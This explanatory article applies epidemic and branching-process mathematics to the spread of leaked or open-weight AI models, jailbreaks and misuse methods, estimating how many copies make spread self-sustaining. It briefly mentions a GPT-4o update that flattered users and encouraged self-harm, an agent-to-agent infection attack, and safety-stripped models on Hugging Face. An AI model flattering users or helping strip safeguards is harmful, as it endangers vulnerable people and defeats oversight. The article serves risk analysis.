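# How many copies or misuses of an AI model it takes for spread to sustain itself

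## What counts as a copy, an attempt and self-sustaining spread

An AI model is stored as a file or a set of files, which people can copy, and people also copy one another's ideas about how to use it. A model that leaves its developer's control, or a trick for misusing a model, may therefore keep spreading long after whoever started it has stopped. It may also die out, for example if a few people download the file and none of them passes it on. The mathematics for distinguishing these outcomes comes from work on epidemics, the extinction of family names, fashions and file-sharing networks. Applying it requires deciding what counts as a case and what "sustaining itself" means, and both questions have more than one reasonable answer.

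### Weights, and who holds them

A model spreads through copies of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US government agency NTIA, describes them as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output for a given input. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model and alter it.

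Most people who use AI never hold a model's weights. They reach the model through a website or an API (a channel by which one program calls on another), and it runs on the company's machines. A model available only in this way is *closed*. The developer of an *open-weight* model puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, likens a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control all your dealings with it. A *leaked* model is one whose developer meant to restrict access to the weights and failed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which reached the public internet a week after Meta began to offer it to selected researchers.

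Once copies are in private hands, leaked and open-weight models are in much the same position. They differ at the start because an open-weight model has an official source that keeps handing out copies, while a leaked one depends on strangers willing to pass it on.

In practice, a developer can take back a closed model but not an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month at the time of writing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". A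 public site can delete its copy, but NTIA points out that people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other means.

People can misuse a model without copying its file. They often misuse closed models with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and a jailbreak can pass from person to person as a few lines of text. The company that runs a closed model may notice the misuse. CBS News describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to ban, and Tse and colleagues add that the developer usually cannot trace misuse to anyone.

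### Four things to count

"How far has the model spread?" could mean how many files sit on people's disks, how many public places offer the file, how many machines are running it, or how many times someone has tried to do harm with it. The following leak is invented, and so is every number in it. Someone posts a stolen model on one website. A month later the position is this:

| What is counted | Number (invented) | How it arises |
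|---|---|---|
| Public download points | 10 | the first post and nine re-uploads |
| Running models | 200 | at any moment, one stored file in 200 is in use |
| Attempted misuses | 3,000 | 100 people make 30 attempts each over the month |
| Stored files | 40,000 | 60,000 downloads, of which people have deleted a third |

The largest figure is 4,000 times the smallest, and a newspaper could honestly report either as the size of the leak. The four figures can also change independently. If the authorities remove nine of the ten download points, the number of stored files stays the same. If one holder offers the model through a free website, the number of running models rises by one, but the number of attempts may rise tenfold.

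Stored files are the hardest copies to count, because nobody can see into private disks. The usual substitute is the download counter on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for certain files on its own servers and collects no information from the user. The counter therefore can't show whether a downloaded file still exists a week later, and it misses every copy that one person hands to another directly. People may also be able to inflate the count. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious repository, posing as an OpenAI model, that showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. Its makers are suspected of faking many of those downloads to make it look trustworthy.

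Public download points are easier to count. Much of the counting so far concerns *safety-stripped* models, which are published models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests (many sources say "uncensored" or "abliterated"). 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 originals of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed versions, most of them from *redistributors*, people who repackage and republish what others have made. The total depends on the search terms. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July under three labels, and CBS News gives more than 8,000 under the single search word "abliterated". Downloads also far outnumber download points. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for stripping safeguards, told the Financial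 Times that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded more than 13 million times, according to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language account of the newspaper's investigation. If his own figures are right, each model was downloaded about 3,700 times on average.

The best evidence on running models is an internet scan described in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Over 293 days, two security companies found 175,108 different machines running Ollama, a program that lets people run models on their own hardware. More than a third of these appeared only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, so the scan found only machines whose owners had changed that setting, and the true number of running models must be higher. The scan also distinguished storing models from running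 them. Machines on home and telecom networks held more models on average than other machines did, but fewer of them were serving a model when scanned. This fits what Tse and colleagues say about the largest models, which take substantial computing power and skill to run but only a comparatively cheap disk to store.

Nobody has a direct count of attempted misuses for models that run on private machines. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main public site for program code, that use safety-stripped models, and classed 411 of them as malicious by design. But an application may never be used, or may be used many times. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the internet scan could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models they saw, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable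 harm. That doesn't show that anyone attempted it. SentinelLABS also warns that an attacker can send work to a stranger's exposed machine, so an attempt doesn't require the attacker to hold a copy.

### The reproduction number

Take one unit, stored files, and follow a single leaked copy. A holds the *initial copy*, one put into circulation from outside before any copying has happened. Everyone else got the file from the person one step up:

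- A
  - B
    - E
      - H
    - F
  - C
  - D
    - G

A passed the file to three people, B to two, D and E to one each, and C, F, G and H to nobody. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new cases that one case directly causes. Only direct links count, so H counts toward E's total and not A's. The first four holders (A, B, C and D) made six new copies, an average of 1.5 each. The generations had 1, 3, 3 and 1 holders, and then the spread stopped. If every later generation had kept up the 1.5 average, each would have been 50% larger than the one before. An average above 1 makes lasting growth possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a young chain can end if a few people in a row pass nothing on.

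Averaging over a whole tree like this one gives a misleading estimate of R. The average for the eight holders is seven eighths, but any chain that has ended averages slightly below 1, however fast it spread at first, because every copy except the first has exactly one parent. Researchers therefore estimate R from early cases, which have had time to cause others. For example, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of an attack that spreads between simulated AI agents through material they share, reports one value for agents infected in the first 15 time steps and another for steps 16 to 30.

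R is also silent about speed. Two files can both have an R of 2, one doubling every day and the other every year.

R always applies to one unit of counting, such as stored files or attempts at misuse. Suppose C, who gave the file to nobody, writes a forum post explaining how to make the model draft convincing fraud emails, and G and H try it. C then has two descendants in the tree of attempts but none in the tree of stored files. We can infer almost nothing about the spread of misuse from the spread of files, and R can be above 1 for files while it is near 0 for misuse.

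Published averages that look like reproduction numbers need the same care. 10a Labs reports that other people repackage each original safety-stripped model 2.4 times on average. This average covers only originals, so it doesn't show that R is above 1. If nobody repackages the repackaged versions, the chain stops after one generation, and the total grows only as fast as people make new originals.

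### Three meanings of "self-sustaining"

*Growth* is the meaning that comes from epidemics. Spread sustains itself in this sense when each case causes more than one other on average, so that R is above 1 and the number of new cases rises from one generation to the next. The threshold is a rate rather than a number of copies. A larger initial batch makes spread less likely to end early by chance (the extinction formulas determine how much less), but if R is 0.5, spread from even a thousand initial copies dies out, with 500 new copies, then 250, then 125. Growth also ends eventually, because R falls as the people who might want the file run out.

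*Persistence* means that the file stays obtainable after its first source has gone, which doesn't require the number of copies to grow. Three archivists who keep a model on their servers and answer every request can preserve it for decades, even if only one person a year asks. Conversely, a file can spread through a community in a month and then vanish because everyone deletes it once the novelty wears off. The threshold for persistence is a number of holders, together with how long each of them stays. Most of what the literature says about the irreversibility of open weights concerns persistence, including Casper and colleagues' claim that open-weight models can spread irreversibly and 10a Labs' claim that repackaged copies stay available after the upstream originals are removed. These claims may well be right, but they don't establish whether the number of copies is rising or falling.

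The third meaning, *critical mass*, applies when some people will not adopt something until enough others have. The number a person waits for is their *adoption threshold*. Spread reaches critical mass when enough people have adopted for the rest to follow. Suppose nobody will try a fraud method until they have seen five others profit from it. Four initial attempts would lead to no others, but five profitable ones may persuade everyone who is watching. A single case can never start an epidemic under these conditions, although it can by chance under ordinary growth.

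A steady level of misuse can look like any of these on a chart without being one. If 50 people a week work out the same jailbreak on their own, use it once and tell nobody, the weekly count can stay at 50 for years while R is zero. Each of these cases is an *outside arrival*, a case that no earlier case caused. A download from an official host is also an outside arrival, as long as earlier downloaders had no part in it. The test is what would happen if the outside supply stopped. If the company fixed the weakness behind the jailbreak, the 50 cases a week would fall to zero, whereas a method that people were learning from one another might continue in an altered form. The answer can also depend on whether one counts new copies or stored ones. If a public host that served 1,000 downloads a month shuts down and no downloader is sharing the file, new copies stop at once but thousands of stored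 copies remain. Those copies make the file persistent only if at least one holder is willing to share it.

### Whether anyone has measured a threshold

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reproduction number, tested a minimum number of holders or found a critical share of users for a leaked model.

This is not very surprising, since an estimate of R needs to know who copied from whom. Methods exist that infer from the weights which model descends from which, but Casper and colleagues judge that charting a platform the size of Hugging Face with them would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and the methods do not yet cope with models blended from several parents. They would not help much with a plain leak anyway. An exact copy has the same weights as its source, so nothing in the two files shows which came first. Tse and colleagues note besides that after a download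 there is no central point from which the developer could watch people redistribute the model. (Their framework does have a chapter on "risk thresholds", but those are limits on how much danger is acceptable, which is a different thing.)

Researchers have measured or modelled R for some related problems. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack's R eventually falls below 1 as uninfected agents run out. This was measured, but on simulated agents over about 50 time steps, where the experimenters could see every link. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models bad behaviour as an epidemic among AI agents whose weights never change, and treats R as something to estimate separately for each deployment. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) models AI-generated text contaminating the data used to train later models. It gives illustrative R values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63 under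 optimistic, middling and pessimistic assumptions. The lowest is so close to 1 that slightly more optimistic assumptions would bring it below 1, and the contamination would no longer sustain itself.

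## The reproduction number and the chance that early copies die out

Even when R is above 1, a leak can die out early. The chance of this depends on R, the number of initial copies, and how unevenly people share them. We can calculate it with a model first built to study surnames.

### The Galton-Watson process

In Victorian England, Francis Galton wondered whether prominent families were dying out because comfort had made them less fertile or just by chance. He devised a model in which each man has a random number of sons, but he couldn't solve it, so he turned to the mathematician Henry William Watson (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012, *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*). Scientists have since used this model, called the *Galton-Watson process*, to study earthquakes, infections and the neutrons in a chain reaction.

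The first copy of a leaked file is generation 0. Its holder passes the file to nobody with probability p₀, to one person with probability p₁, to two people with probability p₂, and so on. These new copies are generation 1. Each of their holders passes the file on with the same probabilities, independently of the others, which produces generation 2. The chain has died out once the holders in a generation make no new copies, although existing files may stay on disks for years. R is the average number of new copies each holder makes, p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + … This model of spread assumes that people who might want the file never run out, which causes little error while there are few copies.

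Suppose (this example is invented) that each holder tosses a coin, gives the file to three people on heads and to nobody on tails. R is then 1.5. Let q be the *extinction probability*, the chance that a chain started by one copy eventually ends. The first toss comes up tails half the time, and the chain ends at once. Otherwise there are three new copies, each of which starts a chain just like the original. Each of these dies out with probability q, so all three do with probability q³. Therefore

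q = 1/2 + q³/2.

Between 0 and 1 this equation has two solutions, 0.618 and 1, and the correct one is 0.618.

The same reasoning works for any list of probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂, …, where pₖ is the probability that a copy makes k new copies. People usually write the list as one formula, the *generating function* G(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + …. (*A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) warns against mistaking the values of G(s) for the probabilities in the list.) For the coin, G(s) = 1/2 + s³/2. If each new copy's chain dies out with probability q, then G(q) is the probability that they all die out. The original copy's chain dies out exactly when they all do, so q = G(q).

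The smaller solution is the right one because the chance that the chain has ended rises towards it with each generation and never passes it. The chance that the chain has ended by generation 1 is p₀, which is G(0). The chance that it has ended by generation 2 is G(G(0)), because each chain that starts from a generation 1 copy must then end within one step. For the coin, repeating this gives 0.5, 0.563, 0.589, 0.602, 0.609 and so on, approaching 0.618. The other solution, 1, always exists because the probabilities in the list add up to 1. Watson mistook it for the answer and concluded that every family eventually dies out. According to Corral and Font-Clos, Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had the correct theorem some 30 years earlier.

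The sequence also shows that most failures come early. In the coin example, about 62% of chains eventually die out, and four in five of those end at the first toss.

### When R is 1 or less

If R is below 1, every chain eventually ends. One initial copy leads on average to R copies in generation 1, R² in generation 2 and Rᵍ in generation g. A generation that exists has at least one copy in it, so the chance that it exists can't be larger than its average size. In the earlier example of a thousand initial copies and an R of 0.5, the average number of new copies falls to about 0.001 by generation 20, so the chance that anyone is still copying the file is below one in a thousand. With a million initial copies, reaching the same level would take only ten more generations.

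When R is exactly 1, the average never shrinks, so the proof that the chain dies out relies on the shape of G. The graph of G rises from p₀ at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1 without getting less steep, and its slope at s = 1 is R. If R is 1 or less, the slope is below 1 everywhere to the left of s = 1, so the graph lies above the diagonal line G(s) = s until they meet at s = 1, and the only solution is q = 1. The one exception is when every holder passes the file to exactly one person. R is then 1, but the graph is the diagonal itself and the chain never ends. If R is above 1, the graph is below the diagonal just before s = 1, so it must have crossed the diagonal earlier, and q is the value of s at that crossing.

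Apart from that case, if R is 1 or less, then q = 1 and qⁿ = 1 for every n, so the spread is certain to die out however many copies it starts with.

When R is exactly 1, every chain eventually dies out, but this can take a long time. If the number of new copies each copy produces follows a geometric distribution (explained below), the chance that a single chain reaches generation g is 1/(g + 1). With a thousand initial copies, there is a 63% chance that at least one chain survives a thousand generations, which is more than 80 years at one generation a month.

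When R is below 1, the average size of the whole *cascade*, meaning the initial copy and all its descendants, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). Each initial copy therefore leads to an average of 2 copies in all if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. A leak of a thousand initial copies with an R of 0.9 would produce about ten thousand in total, which could easily be mistaken for self-sustaining spread. But the total stays proportional to the number of initial copies, so halving them halves the total. Copying can continue for as long as new copies keep arriving from outside.

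Most outbreaks are smaller than these averages, and a few are much larger. Miller shows ten simulated outbreaks in which 30% of cases cause three others and the rest cause none, so that R is 0.9. The average total is 10 cases, but seven outbreaks in ten consist of the first case alone, and a few long ones raise the average. Corral and Font-Clos calculate the sizes for a version in which each case has two chances to cause another. Larger outbreaks become rarer only slowly up to a size of roughly 1/(1 − R)², and quickly beyond it. That size is about 100 when R is 0.9 and about 10,000 when R is 0.99. Sizes vary even more when some cases cause many more others than most do, and *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can then occur with R below 1. So one leak that reaches several hundred people is poor evidence that R is above 1.

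So far every holder has drawn from the same list, but in practice most people who download a model probably keep it to themselves, while a few redistributors post it again. *Computing the final epidemic size distributions of a multi-type Galton–Watson process* (2026) restates a known result for such mixtures, which uses a table of how many new cases of each type a case of each type causes on average. The table's largest eigenvalue replaces R. It is the factor by which the whole mixture eventually grows or shrinks per generation, and extinction is certain if it is 1 or less.

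Suppose, with invented numbers, that each ordinary holder passes the file to an average of 0.5 other ordinary holders, and that one new redistributor appears for every 100 ordinary holders. Each redistributor supplies an average of 20 ordinary holders and 0.5 other redistributors. The reproduction number is then 0.95, so the file eventually dies out even though each redistributor makes about 20 copies. If two new redistributors appear per 100 ordinary holders, the reproduction number rises to 1.13. Someone tracking only the total number of copies might not notice the change for several generations.

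### How many initial copies are enough

When R is above 1, each initial copy fails with probability q. If n initial copies land with people who don't influence one another, all n chains die out with probability qⁿ. Anyone who wants to know when survival is nearly certain has to choose a chance of failure to put up with, ε. Setting qⁿ = ε gives

n = ln ε / ln q,

rounded up to a whole number. (All logarithms here are natural ones.) *Risk Assessment of Novel Coronavirus COVID-19 Outbreaks Outside China* used the same logic for infected travellers, counting a major outbreak as the event that at least one traveller's chain survives.

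Whether the copies are independent matters. If twelve copies are posted on one forum and a moderator deletes them all on the same afternoon, they are closer to one initial copy than to twelve.

R alone doesn't determine q. Three lists of probabilities with the same R of 1.5 give very different answers:

- With a *Poisson* distribution, all holders are equally inclined to share, and each act of sharing happens independently at random. About 22% of holders pass the file to nobody. G(s) is exp(−R(1 − s)), and repeated calculation from 0, as with the coin, gives q = 0.417.
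- A *geometric* distribution arises if holders share at a steady rate until they lose interest, which can happen at any moment. About 40% pass the file to nobody. G(s) is 1/(1 + R(1 − s)), and the equation q = G(q) has the solutions 1 and 1/R, so q = 0.667.
- With a *negative binomial* distribution, holders differ in how inclined they are to share, and the *dispersion* k sets how much. G(s) is (1 + R(1 − s)/k)⁻ᵏ. At k = 0.1 about 76% of holders pass the file to nobody, a few pass it to many, and q = 0.932.

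The negative binomial includes the other two. It equals the geometric distribution when k is 1 and approaches the Poisson as k grows. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* explains that it results when each case has its own average number of new cases, drawn from a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities), and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with that average.

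For 99% certainty, ε is 0.01. Dividing ln ε (−4.605) by ln 0.417 (−0.874) gives 5.3, so 6 initial copies are enough in the Poisson case. The geometric case needs 12 and the negative binomial case 66. The table repeats the calculation for two other values of R. All its figures come from the mathematical model, not from measurements of any AI model's spread.

| R | Poisson | Geometric (k = 1) | Negative binomial (k = 0.1) |
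|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24 copies (q = 0.82) | 49 copies (q = 0.91) | 270 copies (q = 0.98) |
| 1.5 | 6 copies (q = 0.42) | 12 copies (q = 0.67) | 66 copies (q = 0.93) |
| 2 | 3 copies (q = 0.20) | 7 copies (q = 0.50) | 40 copies (q = 0.89) |

An approximation that Corral and Font-Clos derive explains most of the pattern. When R is only slightly above 1, the chance that one chain survives is about 2(R − 1) divided by the variance of the number of new cases per case. The number of copies needed therefore roughly doubles when the variance doubles, and also when R − 1 halves. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* gives the variance of a negative binomial distribution as R + R²/k. At R = 1.5, the variance is 1.5 for the Poisson case, 3.75 for the geometric and 24 for k = 0.1.

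Uneven sharing makes chains less likely to survive, but those that do survive are larger on average. The average size in generation g across all chains, including dead ones, is Rᵍ however unevenly people share. Miller therefore gives the average for chains still alive in generation g as Rᵍ divided by the chance of surviving that long. In later generations at R = 1.5, surviving chains are about 1.7 times the overall average size in the Poisson case and nearly 15 times with k = 0.1. If people share models very unevenly, we should expect most leaks to die out and an occasional one to spread very quickly.

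A run of leaked copies that die out is weak evidence of safety. If copies leak one at a time, with R = 1.5 and k = 0.1, it takes about 15 leaks on average before one founds a lasting chain. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* shows that, when success is this rare, the standard deviation of the number of attempts needed is about as large as its average, and calls that number inherently unpredictable. Twenty leaks in a row would all die out about one time in four, even though R is well above 1.

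The value k = 0.1 comes from diseases, and nobody has checked whether it suits model files. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, analysed outbreak data and found that differences between individuals strongly affect how outbreaks go. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* notes that modellers now commonly use the negative binomial distribution because the Poisson often misses events in which one case infects many. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives a k of about 0.1 for the original COVID-19 virus, 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS. According to the same paper, a small k roughly equals the share of cases that cause 80% of new ones, so k = 0.1 would mean that about a tenth of holders cause about 80% of the spread. That seems plausible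 for files, since one person with a popular website can reach thousands.

Checking this would be difficult, because records of copying tend to miss the people who pass nothing on. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports that estimates of k were about ten times higher when cases with no recorded onward spread were left out. A public site for models lists people who republish a file but not those who only download it. An estimate of k based on re-uploads alone could easily come out at 1 when the true value is 0.1, and at R = 1.5 that error would change the number of copies needed from 66 to 12.

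### The outbreak threshold

In *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, Hartfield and Alizon (2013) estimate how many people must be infected at once before an outbreak is very unlikely to die out by chance. For a homogeneous population, their estimate is "on the order of" 1/ln R, which is about 4.5 infections at R = 1.25 and about 2.5 at R = 1.5.

Despite the name, Hartfield and Alizon's homogeneous population follows the geometric distribution, not the Poisson. Each infection fails with probability 1/R, so all I infections fail with probability (1/R)ᴵ. When I = 1/ln R, this probability is 1/e, or about 37%, whatever R is. An outbreak that has just reached the threshold therefore has about a 63% chance of surviving, which is too low to call "very likely". The formula thus has a built-in cutoff of 1/e, although Hartfield and Alizon claim that their definition avoids an arbitrary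 cutoff. They do say that the result is only an order of magnitude, and they supply the correction. Multiplying 1/ln R by −ln ε brings the chance of dying out down to ε, which is the same formula as before with q = 1/R. For 1%, they round the multiplier up to 5.

Even when R and the distribution are known exactly, the threshold depends on what probability of survival the researcher chooses to require. In the geometric case at R = 1.5, it takes 2 copies for a better than even chance of survival, 6 for 90%, 8 for 95%, 12 for 99% and 18 for 99.9%. For example, *The effect of travel restrictions on the geographical spread of COVID-19* treats an outbreak as occurring once sustained transmission is more than 95% probable, with R = 2.2 and k = 0.1. By the formula above, that takes 23 infections, whereas 99% would take 36.

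The chance of dying out depends as much on how the number of new cases varies from one case to the next as on the average, R. At R = 1.5, spread that starts with 2.5 cases has a 37% chance of dying out if that number follows a geometric distribution, about 12% if it follows a Poisson distribution, and 84% if it follows a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.1.

Hartfield and Alizon adjust their threshold for uneven spread and apply it to two outbreaks. They calculate how many infections it takes for the chance of extinction to fall below 0.1%, and get about 9 for smallpox in Birmingham in 1966 (R = 1.6, k = 0.65) and about 27 for SARS in Singapore in 2003 (R = 1.63, k = 0.16). Both figures look too low. Solving q = G(q) with the same R, k and 0.1% limit gives 19 for smallpox and 55 for SARS, while 9 and 27 infections leave a 3 to 4% chance of extinction. The higher SARS figure also fits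 better with their statement that a k of 0.16 raises the threshold about fourfold compared with a homogeneous population.

The practical lesson of the two cases still holds after the correction. Doctors recognised the smallpox outbreak only at around the 45th case. Singapore had detected 57 SARS cases by the time it brought in strict controls, though some of those people may no longer have been infectious, and only current cases count towards the threshold. Undetected cases make the problem worse, because if only a share p of cases is detected, the number detected at the threshold is only p times the true number. With R = 1.5 and geometric sharing, a leak that has reached 12 active copies has a 99% chance of surviving, but investigators who detect a tenth of all copies will have found only about one.

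In a small community, an outbreak may never reach the threshold of 1/ln R cases, because the spread uses up the people who might want the file. Hartfield and Alizon calculate that R must exceed 1.06 for an outbreak to reach the threshold in a population of 10,000, and 1.34 in a population of 100. A model that interests only the hundred members of one hobby forum could therefore start with an R of 1.2 and never reach it.

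### A test on infections brought into universities

At least one study has compared the formula 1 − qⁿ directly with data. When students returned to UK universities in autumn 2020, the number who arrived infected with COVID-19 varied between universities, and only some universities had large outbreaks. In *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students* (2021), Enright, Hill and colleagues estimated how many infected students arrived at each of 72 universities, using regional infection rates and records of where students came from. They defined a large outbreak as 200 or more reported cases by mid-November, and fitted q to the data on which universities had one.

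The best fit was q = 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.945 to 0.972), which means that about one in 24 arriving infections started a large outbreak. At that value, an outbreak is more likely than not after 17 arriving infections and 99% likely after 108 (82 to 163 across the confidence interval). The share of universities with outbreaks rose with the estimated number of arrivals roughly as the formula predicts, and Enright and colleagues take this as cautious support for the idea that arriving students explain the pattern.

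When Enright and colleagues raised the threshold for a large outbreak from 200 to 400 cases, their best estimate of the chance that one arrival does not start a large outbreak rose to 0.979. The chance that one does had halved, and the number of arrivals needed for 99% certainty of a large outbreak had doubled to 217. In a pure branching process, this change of threshold should make almost no difference, because chains either end while small or grow without limit. In Miller's simulations with R = 2, hardly any outbreaks finish between those extremes. *Interventions targeting non-symptomatic cases can be important to prevent local outbreaks* adds that the split is this clear only when R is not close to 1. Many of the university outbreaks must have stopped between 200 and 400 cases. Testing and isolation may have ended them, R may have been close to 1, or a total of 200 may have been several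 small outbreaks added together, a possibility that Enright and colleagues raise.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A large university receives more infected students and also reaches 200 cases more easily, so infected arrivals and the chance of reaching 200 cases would rise together to some extent even if the formula were wrong. The home addresses came from students enrolled two years earlier. The true number of infectious arrivals may also have been lower than assumed, because some students who felt ill may have delayed their return and some positive tests detect people who are no longer infectious. Enright and colleagues warn against taking the fitted value literally. They are more confident that most chains of infection died out before causing an outbreak, which they attribute partly to how unevenly COVID-19 spreads.

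Even a perfect estimate of the extinction probability, q, would leave R uncertain. A q of 0.958 corresponds to an R of 1.02 if the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, 1.04 if it follows a geometric distribution, and 1.28 if it follows a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.1. Similarly, a record of how many leaked models died out could be enough to estimate how many more leaks it would take for one to survive, but estimating how fast that one would then spread requires knowing how unevenly people share.

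## Steady supply from outside and spread by broadcast

The extinction formulas assume that no new copies arrive from outside after the initial ones. In practice, a popular site supplies new copies of a model every day, and people keep discovering the same misuse independently. With this outside supply, a file or practice can spread widely and last for years even when R stays well below 1.

### Adding outside arrivals

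Since the average cascade has 1/(1 − R) members when R is below 1, a steady supply of a outside arrivals a month makes the total number of new cases a month settle at

a/(1 − R).

Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that 50 people a month work out a fraud method for themselves and that R is 0.6. The total then settles at 125 people a month, of whom 75 copied someone else. If R is 0.3, the total is about 71. Halving the number who work out the method for themselves, with R still at 0.6, halves the total to 62.5.

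If people copy about a month after the case they imitate, the monthly count rises from 50 to 80, 98, 109 and 115, approaching 125. A longer delay slows the rise but doesn't change the level it approaches. If the arrivals stop, the count falls from 125 to 75, then 45, then 27, and drops below one in the tenth month.

The count also varies by chance. Its standard deviation is about 14 if arrivals and copying both follow Poisson distributions, and about 30 if copying is as uneven as k = 0.1. With a standard deviation of 30, months with 95 or 155 cases would be unremarkable. A lasting doubling doesn't show that R has passed 1, because a rise in R from 0.6 to 0.8 is enough to raise the level from 125 to 250. At R = 1 the average grows by 50 every month instead of settling, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

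The formula counts new cases. The number of files in storage is the number of new cases per month multiplied by the average number of months people keep a file. If 125 people a month obtain a file and keep it for ten months on average, about 1,250 files are in storage at any time.

Outside arrivals also matter when R is above 1, because a steady supply turns the minimum number of initial copies into a waiting time. The 66 copies needed at R = 1.5 and k = 0.1 don't have to arrive together. If five arrive each month, one of them starts a lasting chain after about three months on average.

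### A campaign that reached 31,000 people with an R of 0.25

Iribarren and Moro (2011) measured this kind of spread directly in *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading*. They ran a campaign in eleven European countries that invited people to recommend an IT company's newsletter to friends and colleagues, and offered a laptop as a lottery prize. A coded link in each recommendation email recorded who had brought in whom.

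Web pages, emails and advertisements brought in 7,225 people who each sent at least one recommendation. The message reached 31,183 people in all, 77% of them through forwarding. But R among the recipients was 0.246, because only about 8% of them passed the message on, to an average of 2.96 people each. R ranged from 0.154 in France to 0.397 in Spain. Every chain ended, and the largest reached 146 people.

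In the data, 77% of people heard through forwarding even though R was only 0.246, because the data leave out everyone who saw an advertisement and sent nothing. The 7,225 starters are included because they forwarded, and they sent an average of 2.51 recommendations each. The average chain, including its starter, should therefore have 1 + 2.51/(1 − 0.246) = 4.3 people, and the observed average was 4.34.

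Arithmetic nearly guarantees this match, although Iribarren and Moro present it as a sign of the model's accuracy. Once all the chains have ended, their averages have to satisfy the formula, apart from a small discrepancy due to the few people who heard from two senders. The range of chain sizes is a better test. Their model reproduced it when they let some people send far more recommendations than others (2% of senders sent more than ten). With a Poisson distribution, a chain like one in Spain that reached 122 people would occur about once per 10¹² starters.

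They also estimated how far the campaign was from sustaining itself. In countries where a larger share of recipients forwarded the message, each forwarder also sent more copies. If that relationship held at higher shares, R would reach 1 when 19% of recipients forwarded the message to about 5.3 people each. R would therefore quadruple if the share who forward a little more than doubled. This extrapolates from only six groups of countries, but the same pattern is plausible for models, since whatever makes people more willing to share a file may also make them share it with more people.

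The value 0.246 itself says little about model files. The lottery rewarded sharing, and the tracking missed anyone who received a recommendation email second-hand.

### The Bass model

Marketing researchers describe outside supply and imitation together with the *Bass model*, which Frank Bass tested on eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Suppose M people will eventually adopt a product and N have done so already. The number of new adopters per period is

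(α + βN/M)(M − N).

*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, explains α as a constant tendency to adopt, whatever others have done, and βN/M as the effect of word of mouth. (Marketing texts write p and q for α and β.) If β is larger than α, new adoptions rise to a peak and then fall, but if α is larger, they are highest at launch, as with blockbuster films.

In the worked example, a room temperature control unit, α is 0.1, β is 0.41 and M is 16 million. When nobody has adopted, the formula gives αM, or 1.6 million new adopters in the first period. If α were zero, it would give none, and adoption would not start without a first adopter. Any positive α removes the need for a minimum number of first adopters, because the outside term supplies them. A smaller α only delays the growth. For a leaked model, the outside term would cover people who read about it in the news and find the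 download page themselves.

The Bass model can't predict whether a product will fail, because it always predicts that everyone adopts, as Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) point out in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*. The model works with averages, and its adopters never stop influencing others, so a single adopter is enough for everyone to adopt eventually, even when α is zero. β is a rate per period, not a reproduction number, so a β of 0.41 doesn't mean that each adopter brings in fewer than one other person over time.

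Integrating the two terms separately gives the share of adopters each accounts for. The outside term's share is (α/β) ln(1 + β/α), or about 40% in the example. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give typical averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 for α and 0.38 to 0.53 for β, which put the outside share between about 1% and 21%. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that imitation explains most adoption.

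But researchers usually get such estimates by fitting the formula to total sales over time, and total sales can't show who copied whom. Goel, Watts and Goldstein note that the S-shaped curve people often take as a sign of imitation can also result from advertising, or from some buyers being keener than others. Records of individual adoptions show a very different pattern.

### How far online chains go

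Goel, Watts and Goldstein collected such records for seven online products and kinds of content. In three cases they could see directly who had brought in whom, for example through personal links. In the other four they knew people's contacts and credited each adoption to that person's first contact to adopt. This rule probably overstates imitation, since friends with similar tastes may adopt the same thing independently.

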